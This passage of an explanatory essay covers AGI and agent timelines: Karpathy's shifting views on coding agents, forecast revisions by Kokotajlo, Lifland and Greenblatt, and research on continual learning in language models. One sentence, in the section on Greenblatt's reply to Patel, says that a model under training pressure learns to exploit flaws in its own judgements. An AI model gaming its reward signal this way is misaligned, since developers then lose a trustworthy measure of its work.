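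Patel also suggested that much of the work on self-driving had gone into basic perception and common sense, such as understanding what a person waving at the roadside wants. Language models already have much of this, so putting them into a new occupation might be more like taking a working self-driving car to a new city, which is difficult but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy wasn't fully persuaded. He agreed that language models were more general than a driving system, but they still made too many mistakes for him to assume they would carry over to new work so easily.

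Karpathy conceded more about cost. Each additional self-driving taxi requires building another car, while another copy of a model needs only computing power. He said that working with bits was "a million times easier" than anything involving the physical world, and that he would expect much faster adoption. Law, insurance and public opinion could still slow it down. People had disabled Waymo's cars by putting traffic cones on them, and he expected office agents to face something similar.

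The self-driving analogy doesn't produce a figure of ten years either. Karpathy refused to say that self-driving had taken a decade, because a Carnegie Mellon University truck was already driving itself in 1986 and he didn't consider the job finished in 2025. He would consider it finished when people no longer needed driving licences. By that standard, the gap between demonstration and product was nearly forty years and growing. His estimate of ten years for agents therefore already assumes that the advantages of software will shorten the timeline considerably, and he didn't explain how he decided by how much.

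He may also have underrated how far self-driving had come. He described Waymo's deployment as minimal and uneconomical and suspected that its cars got more remote help from people than passengers realised, though he admitted he didn't know the details of its system. Mowshowitz noted that Waymo had grown from 100,000 rides a week in August 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025. That was still a tiny share of American car journeys, but the technology seems to work and to be spreading.

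### What changed in December 2025

Within weeks of the interview, Karpathy went from writing most of his code by hand to leaving most of it to agents. Agents wrote about 20% of his code in November and about 80% in December, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. He called this the biggest change to how he programmed in about two decades. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced. He credited better models that stayed coherent for longer and kept going on large tasks, though he said there were "a number of asterisks".

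His example was a dashboard for analysing video. He described what he wanted in plain English, and an agent built it in half an hour, dealing with problems along the way. Three months earlier this would have taken him a weekend, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*.

The Decoder's earlier headline overstated Karpathy's October remarks by saying he called AI agents "useless". When he said "they just don't work", he was explaining why Patel couldn't give them his employees' jobs, and he had just praised them as tools. But he did change his mind about coding. In October he dismissed the excitement about AI-written code as "slop" and said autocomplete suited him best. By the end of December, agents were writing most of his code.

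How much this should shorten Karpathy's ten-year estimate depends on which of his reasons it affects. In October he had mentioned that agents sometimes went off the rails, but he had not listed staying coherent through a long task among the gaps. He had also said that models were bad at code nobody had written before. A video dashboard doesn't test that, because programmers have built many dashboards. He also did not report that agents had begun to remember what people told them from one job to the next.

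In January he still told anyone whose code mattered to watch the agents closely. He said they no longer made simple syntax errors, but they made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, failed to ask when something was unclear, and wrote a thousand lines where a hundred would do. He compared these mistakes to those of a slightly careless junior developer. That comparison is partly favorable by the standard he set in October, since companies do hire junior developers.

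In 2026, Karpathy spoke increasingly about the limits of the person directing the agents. When the podcast host Sarah Guo suggested that users like her were now the constraint, he agreed and called it "a skill issue", according to a transcript published by Versolexis. In another interview, quoted in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he said he felt he was becoming a bottleneck because he still had to work out what to build, whether it was worth doing and how to direct his agents. An agent that could replace an employee would take over some of those decisions.

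The podcaster Rob Wiblin described Karpathy's change of view as a complete reversal, one of many that winter. But Wiblin found the evidence of acceleration less decisive than it first looked, partly because models still struggled with complicated real-world tasks.

### A decade since 2023

Karpathy doesn't appear to have withdrawn the ten-year estimate in 2026. In his January and February posts, he described a leap in programming but gave no new date for AGI.

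One article from the middle of the year seems to show him repeating the estimate. Wallstreetcn's *Karpathy最新Agent观点* ("Karpathy's latest views on agents") reported him as saying that agents are easy to imagine and demonstrate, but that anyone who wants to make them work should be ready to spend ten years on it. He gave self-driving and virtual reality as precedents.

The talk was at least three years old. The article matches, point for point, a recording apparently made at a hackathon and summarised in Video Highlight's *Andrej Karpathy on Why you should work on AI AGENTS!*. The recording's description credits two Twitter posts, whose ID numbers encode the time of posting. Both date from 24 June 2023, so Karpathy must have given the talk by then. He said that people building agents probably wouldn't use RL at all, and that independent developers were ahead of the big laboratories. These claims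 also fit 2023, since neither plausibly described agents in 2026.

Karpathy had therefore been saying that agents would take about a decade, and comparing them with self-driving cars, for more than two years before Patel interviewed him. Nanochat gave him a new reason for caution in 2025, but he had already made the estimate. Taken literally, the estimate moved from 2033 in mid-2023 to 2035 in October 2025. He may have been talking about a less demanding kind of agent in 2023, or using "a decade" as a round number both times. Either way, he did not announce a later date. His view reached a much larger audience in 2025, when many people in the industry expected AGI within a few years.

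## Forecasters who moved their dates later but expected the gaps to close

Unlike Karpathy, who gave only a round number, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt publish their probabilities and revise them in public, so readers can date each change and compare it with the reason given. In 2025, all three moved their forecasts to later dates. Their reasons were mostly different from Patel's, and the two who answered him directly, Kokotajlo and Greenblatt, expected AI to take over AI research before it could learn a job as well as a person does.

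### How the medians moved

Lifland was a main author of *AI 2027* and worked on its timelines forecast. In their forecasts, he and Kokotajlo define AGI as AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI Futures Project has compiled the history of both forecasters' median AGI dates.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Median for AGI | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
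| Kokotajlo | January 2025 | 2027 | No change since late 2022 |
| Kokotajlo | February 2025 | 2028 | The benchmarks-and-gaps argument, and probably the slowdown in pretraining |
| Kokotajlo | August 2025 | End of 2029 | A conversation with Greenblatt, whose analysis he broadly accepted |
| Kokotajlo | November 2025 | About 2030 | Events running somewhat slower than *AI 2027* |
| Kokotajlo | January 2026 | December 2030 | The AI Futures Model, with smaller assumed speedups of AI research |
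| Lifland | December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from a forecasting model, and higher scores than he expected on a test of AI research tasks |
| Lifland | April 2025 | 2031 | Two versions of that model, which gave 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder |
| Lifland | July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools slowed developers down |
| Lifland | November 2025 | 2035 | Intermediate results from the AI Futures Model |

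If a forecast that gives only a year means the middle of that year, Kokotajlo's median moved about three and a half years later between January 2025 and January 2026. Lifland's moved about as much between April 2025 and January 2026, when he put it at the start of 2035. The passing of time explains only a few months of each shift.

In previous years, both had moved their dates earlier by much larger amounts. Kokotajlo's median fell from around 2070 in 2018, judging by a probability he entered on a forecasting site, to 2030 by November 2020. Lifland's fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2035 by mid-2024, and was about the same at the end of 2025. Their most recent dates were still early compared with those of the wider field. A 2023 survey of AI academics produced a median of 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined AGI.

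### Adding up the gaps

In February 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that the benchmarks-and-gaps argument had convinced him to move his AGI forecast from 2027 to 2028. He suspected that he was ready to accept the argument because of events such as the pretraining slowdown, in which larger pretraining runs brought smaller gains than before.

The argument came from *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, 2025), which tried to predict when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder" internally. With 5% of its computing power, the company could run 30 times as many of these agents as it has research engineers, and each would finish coding tasks 30 times faster than its best engineer. The agents only have to write the code, not decide which experiments are worth running.

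The calculation starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks such as writing scripts to train a model or making code run faster. The median human score was 0.12 after two hours of work and 0.66 after eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, scored about 0.6 when it could submit the best of several attempts. Lifland and Jurkovic treated 1.5, about the level of the best human, as the point where the test stops being informative. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores and projected that models would reach 1.5 sometime in 2026.

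A model with that score would still fall well short of a superhuman coder, because RE-Bench tasks are short and tidy and need little background knowledge. So Lifland and Jurkovic listed the remaining gaps and estimated how many months each would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch did the same independently.

| Gap | What the AI must now be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
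|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Projects that take a person a month, 80% of the time, with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Work in codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | Do the exact projects an AI company is working on | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
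| Cost and speed | Do all this 30 times faster, with 30 times as many agents as engineers | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | Whatever the list has left out | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Lifland's figures add up to about three and a half years and FutureSearch's to more than six. Each figure is the median of a very wide range (for feedback loops, Lifland's 80% interval runs from 0.8 to 45 months), so the forecasting model draws random values thousands of times instead of adding the medians. It also allows for AI speeding up the research. In April 2025 the results were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. Lifland's revisions in May moved his result to 2030.

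The first row includes the reliability requirement. A model's 50% time horizon is four to six times its 80% horizon, a difference of two to two and a half doublings. Elsewhere in the forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that horizons doubled every four and a half months, so requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% adds about nine months to a year. That delay is much shorter than Karpathy's march of nines would suggest, because they required much less reliability. They thought somewhat less than 50% would be enough if an AI's abilities were as even as those of a company's engineers, but chose 80% because they expected AI to remain more uneven.

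No row covers continual learning. The nearest is specialisation, which Lifland thought would take less than two months because developers can usually fine-tune a model for a particular use quickly. Patel's story about the macrophages doesn't refute this, because a superhuman coder has to fit only one workplace, the company that trains it. That company can afford a special training run that no biology laboratory would pay for. The method therefore assumes that an AI company can automate its own programming without continual learning, not that continual learning will be easy. The last row allows five and a half months in case this or something else is wrong.

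That last row is the easiest to dispute. According to one objection in *Comments on AI 2027*, people have poor intuitions about which abilities a task requires, so they keep finding new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. Someone replying on the same page accepted the warning but argued that earlier benchmarks had been more obviously far from superhuman coding than this one. In FutureSearch's *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, the forecasters allowed almost fifteen months for unknown gaps, but still moved their final median to November 2033, almost two years later than they had calculated.

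The argument lengthened Kokotajlo's timeline but had helped to shorten Lifland's, as Lifland explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. Early in 2024, Kokotajlo thought that models were already very good at most things except staying reliable over long tasks, and that more training aimed at this might be enough. On current trends, he knew of no benchmark that models would take beyond 2027 to master. Adding up the gaps gave him a reason to expect a delay after models mastered the benchmarks. Lifland had been expecting AGI in the mid-2030s, and the same exercise produced earlier dates than he thought it would.

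### Two replies to Patel

When Patel published his June essay, Kokotajlo found most of their dates surprisingly close. Kokotajlo gave even odds of a superhuman coder by early 2028. He thought this roughly matched Patel's 2028 milestone of an AI that can do a small business's taxes, though he said the two might be some months apart. The match is loose because a programming agent works in text and can run tests, while a tax agent has to get invoices from people who may not answer email.

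Patel had given 2032 as his date for AI that learns on the job, but Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo didn't claim to know how it would work. He argued that superhuman coders would speed up the search for better algorithms and that fully automating research would speed it up again, so an invention that intuitively belonged in 2032 would arrive later in the same year as full automation. Before that, he expected crude versions in which developers trained a model every week, and eventually every day, on data from its own work.

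Kokotajlo bases his date for continual learning on his date for automated programming. By the end of 2025, he had pushed back his date for fully automated coding to late 2029. By his own reasoning, the end of 2028 was then too early for an even chance of human-like learning, even though what he knew about learning itself had not changed.

Like Patel, Greenblatt had a median of roughly 2032 for when things go "crazy", and he doubted that companies could automate most white-collar work without further progress in AI. He disagreed with Patel about what was missing. Patel had contrasted the deliberate way people learn with RL, but Greenblatt thought that people on the job mostly do something similar to RL. They see for themselves or hear from a colleague that a piece of work went well or badly, and they adjust.

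On this view, models were worse at judging their own work and learned less from each attempt. Their judgements weren't reliable enough to train on, because a model under training pressure learns to exploit any flaw in them. Greenblatt called these differences of degree and thought developers were reducing both. He suspected that ordinary fine-tuning with a little RL would already work for Patel's podcast tasks, but that nobody had made it into a convenient product.

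A difference of degree can still take a long time to close, so this reply doesn't by itself support an earlier date. Greenblatt's stronger point was that something other than a lack of learning after release was keeping models from doing most useful tasks, which would explain why companies hadn't tried harder to add it. He expected companies to compensate for slow learning with huge numbers of practice tasks, more computing power and the ability to train a model once and run it everywhere. He thought they would probably automate AI research fully before any model learned as efficiently as the best people. He added that if a model did learn that efficiently, the computing power already available would make it vastly superhuman almost at once.

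### Greenblatt's update after GPT-5

Greenblatt forecasts a different milestone, the full automation of AI research and development. He lowered his probabilities in August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). At the start of 2025 he had given a 25% chance that AI would reach the milestone by the start of 2029, which he cut to 15%, and a 50% chance by the start of 2033, which he cut to 45%.

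Greenblatt told a commenter on Redwood Research's blog that most of his update came from other developments in 2025, not GPT-5. He had thought it plausible that a large increase in reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress, with models by then completing eight-hour programming tasks half the time. Progress was fast, but slower than that. Time horizons on the tasks used by METR, the organisation that measures them, had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. He thought much of the improvement might have come from a single jump when OpenAI released o3.

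He expected a doubling time of about 170 days from then on. Four years contain between eight and nine such doublings, enough to lengthen a horizon of 25 minutes to a working month. He was applying this to the 80% horizon, so models would complete month-long tasks reliably in about 2029. He gave this about a 25% chance of happening by the start of 2028. Automating research engineering outside the benchmark would then take perhaps two more years, and automating the rest of AI research would take between three months and a year and a half.

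Kokotajlo accepted the general direction but put AGI somewhat earlier, at the end of 2029. Much of the difference came from disagreement over whether each doubling in the length of tasks models can handle would take less time than the one before. A two-month project may need hardly any skills that a one-month project doesn't, and if so, progress should speed up as tasks get longer. Kokotajlo gave about a 35% chance that this would at least halve the average doubling time before models could handle month-long tasks. Greenblatt gave 10 or 15%, because the trend so far looked steady.

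Neither of them argued in August that the absence of continual learning had become more worrying. Greenblatt had moved later because a burst of progress he thought possible didn't come, and he still had far shorter timelines than most researchers. He was a sceptic only by comparison with companies such as Anthropic, which expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. He explained his doubts about that date in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

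### Smaller speedups

At the end of December, Kokotajlo, Lifland and two colleagues replaced the forecasting models behind *AI 2027*. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduces a slightly easier milestone, the automated coder, which is an AI that can replace an AI company's entire coding staff. It extends the trend in METR's time horizons based on computing power and better algorithms rather than the passage of time, so the trend slows if investment slows and speeds up if AI begins to do useful research.

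In the stage after the automated coder, AI acquires "research taste", the ability to choose good directions and learn from experiments. The model treats AI research as fully automated only once AI matches the best human researcher at this. It then estimates, very roughly, how long AI takes to surpass top experts at everything else.

With typical settings, the old models gave 2027 or 2028 as the date for a superhuman coder, and the new one gave 2032. According to AI Futures Project, the change came mostly from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding, and these corrections mattered more than any new evidence. The date is sensitive to this assumption. For example, if five years of progress remained at the present pace, AI assistance that made research 50% faster on average would shorten the wait to 40 months, while assistance that made it only 10% faster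 would shorten it to nearly 55.

The disappointing agents of 2025 also affected this calculation, because a tool that slows developers down, or that Karpathy struggles to use while writing nanochat, is not accelerating AI research much. Lifland had cited such evidence in July. It led him to move his dates later, but it was not evidence about whether models would learn to learn.

Kokotajlo's gut feeling was that an automated coder was no more than five years away, but he moved his date later because he mostly deferred to the model over his intuitions. He remained unimpressed by arguments about the limits of current methods, having watched "one vaunted limitation after another being overcome" for ten years. But he found two limitations especially plausible, continual learning and data efficiency, the same two that Patel stressed. He thought there had been some progress on both, but wasn't sure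 how much.

Lifland moved his median for an automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 to account for anything the model had missed. He gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it wouldn't arrive before 2085.

### What the newspapers compared

In January 2026 several newspapers presented the new model as a dramatic retreat. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027".

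But 2027 was the old mode, and the medians moved less. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030 in April 2025, and Kokotajlo's was early 2028 in June. At the end of the year, their medians for an automated coder, an easier milestone, were mid-2032 and late 2029. Each had moved later by about two years, or a little more after adjusting for the easier milestone. The forecasting model's result had moved by three to five years, but Lifland had never fully trusted the old model and had already placed his median more than a year after its result.

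AI Futures Project also objected that The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had attributed the dates on its website to Kokotajlo, when the site was using Lifland's settings. The group conceded that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently, and it changed the site's default settings to Kokotajlo's.

### Earlier again in 2026

By the time these articles appeared, programmers were finding the newest coding agents far more useful than those of the autumn. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) could find no progress on continual learning that would explain this. The best explanation he had heard was that more data and computing power had made agents less likely to go wrong at each step of a long task.

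In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's to mid-2030. Their AGI medians moved about a year and a half earlier, to around mid-2029 for Kokotajlo and mid-2033 for Lifland. New models had continued the fast trend in time horizons, and Kokotajlo now thought that horizons were doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, a judgement based on how much one model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him rather than on a measurement. That change shortens his forecast by about one and a half doublings, or six months.

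The group looked for better evidence than time horizons, partly because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs. By August its preferred measure was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated it at 2 and thought the excess over 1 was doubling every five months. If an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, the excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19). That would take 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028.

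The date depends heavily on the uplift assumed for August. If the true uplift was only 1.2, the same calculation gives the spring of 2029. An uplift of 1.2 was the top of the range in a METR study, which METR itself thought was biased downward. Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at 4 in an April survey, but people often overestimate how much AI helps them.

Forecasts based on revenue and on time horizons produced similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is less impressive than it would be if separate groups had made the forecasts, because the same few people chose the settings for all of them. AI Futures Project acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Overall, its timelines became only slightly shorter in August. The forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without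 governments slowing it down, which the group had previously left unclear. AI Futures Project had not published another timelines update by late November.

The August update also compared the world with the *AI 2027* scenario and found that events were moving about 70–90% as fast, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. An automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%. Running only a little late after sixteen months is a good result for a detailed scenario, and its prediction that early 2026 would be about the automation of coding did particularly well. But the scenario doesn't introduce even a crude form of continual learning until early 2027, so the August 2026 comparison could not test whether Kokotajlo was right about it.

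Greenblatt lowered his chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from 25% at the start of 2025 to 15% that August, but by April 2026 he had raised it to about 26%. He explained the increase in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). Several models in a row had exceeded his expectations, and he had seen agents finish software projects that would take a person months or years, as long as the results were easy to check. On such projects, an agent can write its own tests and keep correcting its mistakes until it passes them. Greenblatt had expected time horizons on this kind of work to be about four times those on METR's tasks, and now estimated they were about twenty times as long.

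In two of Greenblatt's trials, agents did what he judged to be 3 to 12 months of useful work on large pieces of software. On a difficult AI research problem, they made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress. They were bad at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue, and spent most of their time on minor adjustments. Greenblatt thought this kind of judgement was improving much more slowly than agents' other abilities. He gave early 2031 as his median for the point when an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020. He expected AI that surpasses the top experts in nearly everything about three and a half years after that.

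## Can a model learn a job after its training has ended?

Patel saw no obvious way to make the language models of 2025 learn on the job. Mowshowitz thought that existing techniques, perhaps ten of them working together, would nearly do it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum whose comment Mowshowitz quotes, suspected that the limitation would last until someone discovered a trick, as had happened with reasoning models. Whether existing techniques are enough matters for timelines because companies can combine known techniques within a few years, but no one can predict when a discovery will happen.

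The known techniques either save text for the model to read again or change its weights.

### What happens when a user corrects a model

Suppose a bookkeeper tells a model that her firm records taxi fares as client costs, although the model has been putting them under travel.

1. The software splits her message into tokens and adds them to the context.
2. For each token, the layers of the network compute keys and values, which are lists of numbers. A key works like a label, and the value holds the content filed under it. The software stores them in a key-value cache.
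3. When the model writes its next entry, it compares each new token with the stored keys and draws on the values that match best. The correction now affects what it writes, so the next taxi fare goes into the right account.
4. The weights stay as they were, because the training procedure doesn't run while a customer is using the model.
5. The session ends. The next one begins with the same weights and an empty context, and the model puts taxi fares under travel again.

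Developers have practical reasons for working this way. One set of weights serves a huge number of customers, so a change made for this bookkeeper would affect how the model works for everyone else too. Developers also test a model before release, and the results would be a less reliable guide to a model that kept changing.

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compared the result to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but cannot form new ones. Within the session, though, the model may be learning in much the same way as it does in training. In his October 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy described research on networks that received pairs of numbers lying on a line and had to continue the pattern. Researchers found something inside the networks that resembled gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights during training. Karpathy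 thought that language models might do something similar whenever they pick up a pattern from their context. If so, they can already learn from a correction and mainly lack a place to store what they learned.

### Thirty-five million to one

Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy*, suggested a reason why models seem so much sharper about what is in front of them than about what they learned in training. He compared how much a model stores per token in each case, using the version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per weight, the calculation for training is:

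70 billion × 16 bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.07 bits per token

The context takes up far more space. This model has 80 layers, and for every token each layer stores eight keys and eight values, each a list of 128 two-byte numbers:

80 × (8 + 8) × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes per token

That is 320 kilobytes, or about 2.6 million bits, which is 35 million times as much as 0.07 bits. Patel wondered whether the difference was relevant, and Karpathy thought it was. He called what a model keeps from training a "hazy recollection" and compared the context to a person's working memory. He said a model asked about a book from memory gives a roughly correct answer but does much better with the chapter in its context.

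The calculation compares storage space, which can be very different from the amount of information stored. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to specify the next token in a text. The model can recompute the cache by rereading the text with the same weights, so each token adds at most 17 bits of new information. This cuts the ratio from 35 million to about 230.

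The training figure is also low because the model read so many tokens. If a company fine-tuned the same model on a million tokens of its own documents, the same division would give about 1.1 million bits of weights per token. Patel's calculation therefore doesn't show that weights are a poor place to store what a worker learns in one job.

### Saving text

Storing 320 kilobytes per token makes it hard to keep a session going indefinitely. A million tokens would take up about 330 gigabytes, slightly more than the combined memory of four Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. A worker who reads, writes and hears 50,000 tokens a day would get through about six million in six months, and the cache for those would take up two terabytes. Newer designs store less per token, but the cache still grows every day, as does the work of comparing each new token with all the earlier ones.

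A summary takes up much less space, but details have to be left out before it's clear which ones the model will need, which is why Claude Code undid Patel's optimisation.

Memory files let a model save notes for later sessions. The bookkeeper's rule about taxis would be easy to save, because it fits in a sentence. Once the notes no longer fit in the context, the software has to retrieve the relevant ones. Typically it turns every note into a list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and loads the few notes closest to the current request. This can fail if a relevant note doesn't resemble the request. For example, the software might not retrieve the taxi rule when the bookkeeper uploads a receipt from a ride-hailing app. Notes also go out of date, and some skills are hard to put into words, which was the point of Patel's saxophone example.

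*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) measured how much agents gained from these methods. It uses sequences of related problems in six fields, each with hidden regularities that a model couldn't know from its training. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database. The tables have cryptic names, and prices are in cents for some goods and dollars for others. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and it scores higher if it makes fewer. Halfway through, the tables get new names and formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

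The researchers ran each system once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every problem. They defined the gain as:

(score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

A system that scored 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it would have a gain of 25%, because experience took it a quarter of the way from its starting point to a perfect score. These were the average gains for two of the models:

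| How the system kept its experience | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| The developer's own coding agent, which summarises long histories | 23.9% | 14.6% |
| Notes written by the model | 18.2% | 7.8% |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories automatically | – | 20.2% |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons | – | 8.6% |

Asawa and colleagues concluded that simply keeping the full history worked better than dedicated memory systems. The evidence is mixed, since Mem0 did as well as the full history with GPT-5.4, and the margin of error on the full-history result was nine percentage points. But no memory system clearly beat the full history, and ACE did much worse despite costing the most to run. The sequences were only tens of problems long, which favours keeping the whole history, and this would be much harder over six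 months of work.

Even the best system gained only about a quarter of what was possible. Agents often kept mistaken early conclusions after feedback showed that they were wrong, and no system learned much on a set of epidemiological studies. Lost memory can't explain most of this, because the agents with the full history generally had every earlier problem in front of them and still failed to draw the right lessons. The results fit Patel's emphasis on what disappears when a session ends less well than Greenblatt's 2025 diagnosis that models were poor judges of their own work.

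### Retraining between sessions

A developer could instead collect records of a model's work, select the parts that went well and train the model on them. Kokotajlo expected this kind of periodic fine-tuning to happen every week and eventually every day. For personal preferences like Patel's, Mowshowitz suggested a cheaper version called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, so a company can keep a separate set for each customer. He thought the developer could also fine-tune the whole system from time to time.

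The best-known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. A network uses the same weights for many tasks, so adjusting them for a new task can make it worse at old ones. Researchers demonstrated this in 1989, according to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026). In 2016 and 2017, researchers developed several partial remedies for deep networks, including mixing old examples into the new training data, penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, and adding new parts to the network.

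This forgetting can be severe in language models. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin and colleagues (2025) taught a model new facts and then retested it on general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning and by 71% with LoRA. When they updated only the memory slots that the new facts activated unusually strongly, the model learned just as much and its score fell by 11%.

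Developers avoid much of this when they prepare a new release, because they still have the old training data and can mix it in. A factory may not have that option. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied models that predict when machines at Bosch will need maintenance. Over five years, the data grew to cover 25 product configurations, and the machines produced too much sensor data to keep it all and retrain repeatedly. Continual-learning methods reduced cost measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives that included plain fine-tuning. So updating weights on the job can already be useful when the task is narrow and the outcome is easy to measure. A bookkeeper's job is much broader, and a wrong entry may not come to light until the annual audit.

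Networks can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things, as Dohare and colleagues showed in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Nature, 2024). They trained a network to distinguish two kinds of object in photographs, then another two, and so on for thousands of tasks. They tested it only on the current pair, so forgetting earlier pairs didn't lower its score. Accuracy was close to 90% on early tasks but had fallen to about 77% by the 2,000th, roughly what a simple linear model achieves.

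Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a small fraction of the network's least-used units to random values. With this steady supply of fresh units, the network kept learning well. The networks were much smaller than language models, and a company that fine-tuned a model weekly would do so only 52 times a year. Loss of plasticity is therefore probably a bigger threat to a system that never stops learning than to Kokotajlo's weekly updates.

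Fine-tuning for each customer has a commercial drawback too. An anonymous commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten pointed out that each company would need its own version of the model and would have to repeat the fine-tuning whenever the developer released a better one. Leading developers released new models every few months in 2026. Customers can give a file of notes to a new model straight away, but weights trained for an old model generally don't fit a new one. Companies may therefore prefer to store experience as text, even if weights would store it better.

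### Weights that change during use

Some researchers want the model to update its own weights while it works. Google Research announced one such design in November 2025, in a post by Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025), *Introducing Nested Learning*. They started from the Transformer, the design behind almost all large language models. Its attention mechanism takes in every new token immediately, while the layers that hold most of its knowledge never change after training.

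Hope, their experimental model, adds a range of memories between these extremes. Some of its layers update frequently, so they adapt quickly but soon overwrite what they have learned. Others update rarely and retain what they learn for longer. If the fast layers forget something, the model can partly recover it from the slow ones. Another component learns how to change itself, including how large its updates should be.

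To test the idea, Behrouz and colleagues modified Llama models with about 3 billion and 8 billion weights, then trained them on another 15 billion tokens. The models had to sort short texts into categories that were introduced in stages, such as 77 kinds of questions from bank customers. The modified models were more accurate than the same models relying on their context alone, and beat two existing continual-learning methods.

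Hope did less well when it had to find facts hidden in long texts. These were the results for texts of 16,000 tokens:

| Task | Transformer | Hope | Hope with standard attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a passkey | 79.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Find a number | 94.2% | 78.2% | 94.4% |
| Find a long identification code | 40.8% | 24.8% | 42.4% |
| Find one item among many similar ones | 61.4% | 14.8% | 60.8% |

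Google credited Hope with "superior memory management" on tests of this kind, but the chart in its post compared Hope only with other alternatives to the Transformer. The last column suggests that updating weights works best as an addition to the context. A worker needs both, because it has to understand how a client likes things done and also read invoice numbers correctly.

Outsiders have had little chance to check these results on a large model. According to *HOPE*, an unofficial reproduction, no official code or weights exist. The reproduction's model has 30.6 million weights, and the version of Llama that Patel used in his calculation has more than two thousand times as many. Asawa and colleagues mention several other ways to update weights during use but tested none of them, so their benchmark can't show whether any would outperform a long context on realistic work.

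### Richard Sutton: all learning is continual

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and joint winner of the 2024 Turing Award, argued on Patel's podcast in September 2025 that adding memory to a language model is the wrong approach. He sees intelligence as the ability to achieve goals by learning from experience. An animal acts, sees what happens and adjusts throughout its life. In Sutton's view, a language model learns to predict what a person would write rather than what will happen in the world. It has no goal outside the text, so after its release it has no standard for telling good actions from bad ones and learning from the difference.

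Sutton also drew on his essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Many people cite the essay in support of large language models, but Sutton thought these models might become another example of what it warned against, because they depend so heavily on human-written text. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

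In 2026 Sutton was pursuing this idea at a new company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he objected to the phrase "continual learning" because he thought all learning was continual and only the AI field had come to think otherwise. The two founders base their approach on the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. Everything an agent knows is therefore an approximation, and the agent has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is currently in. If they are right, no amount of training before release will be enough. They also consider relying on synthetic data "a big mistake", because a simulator is always simpler than the world.

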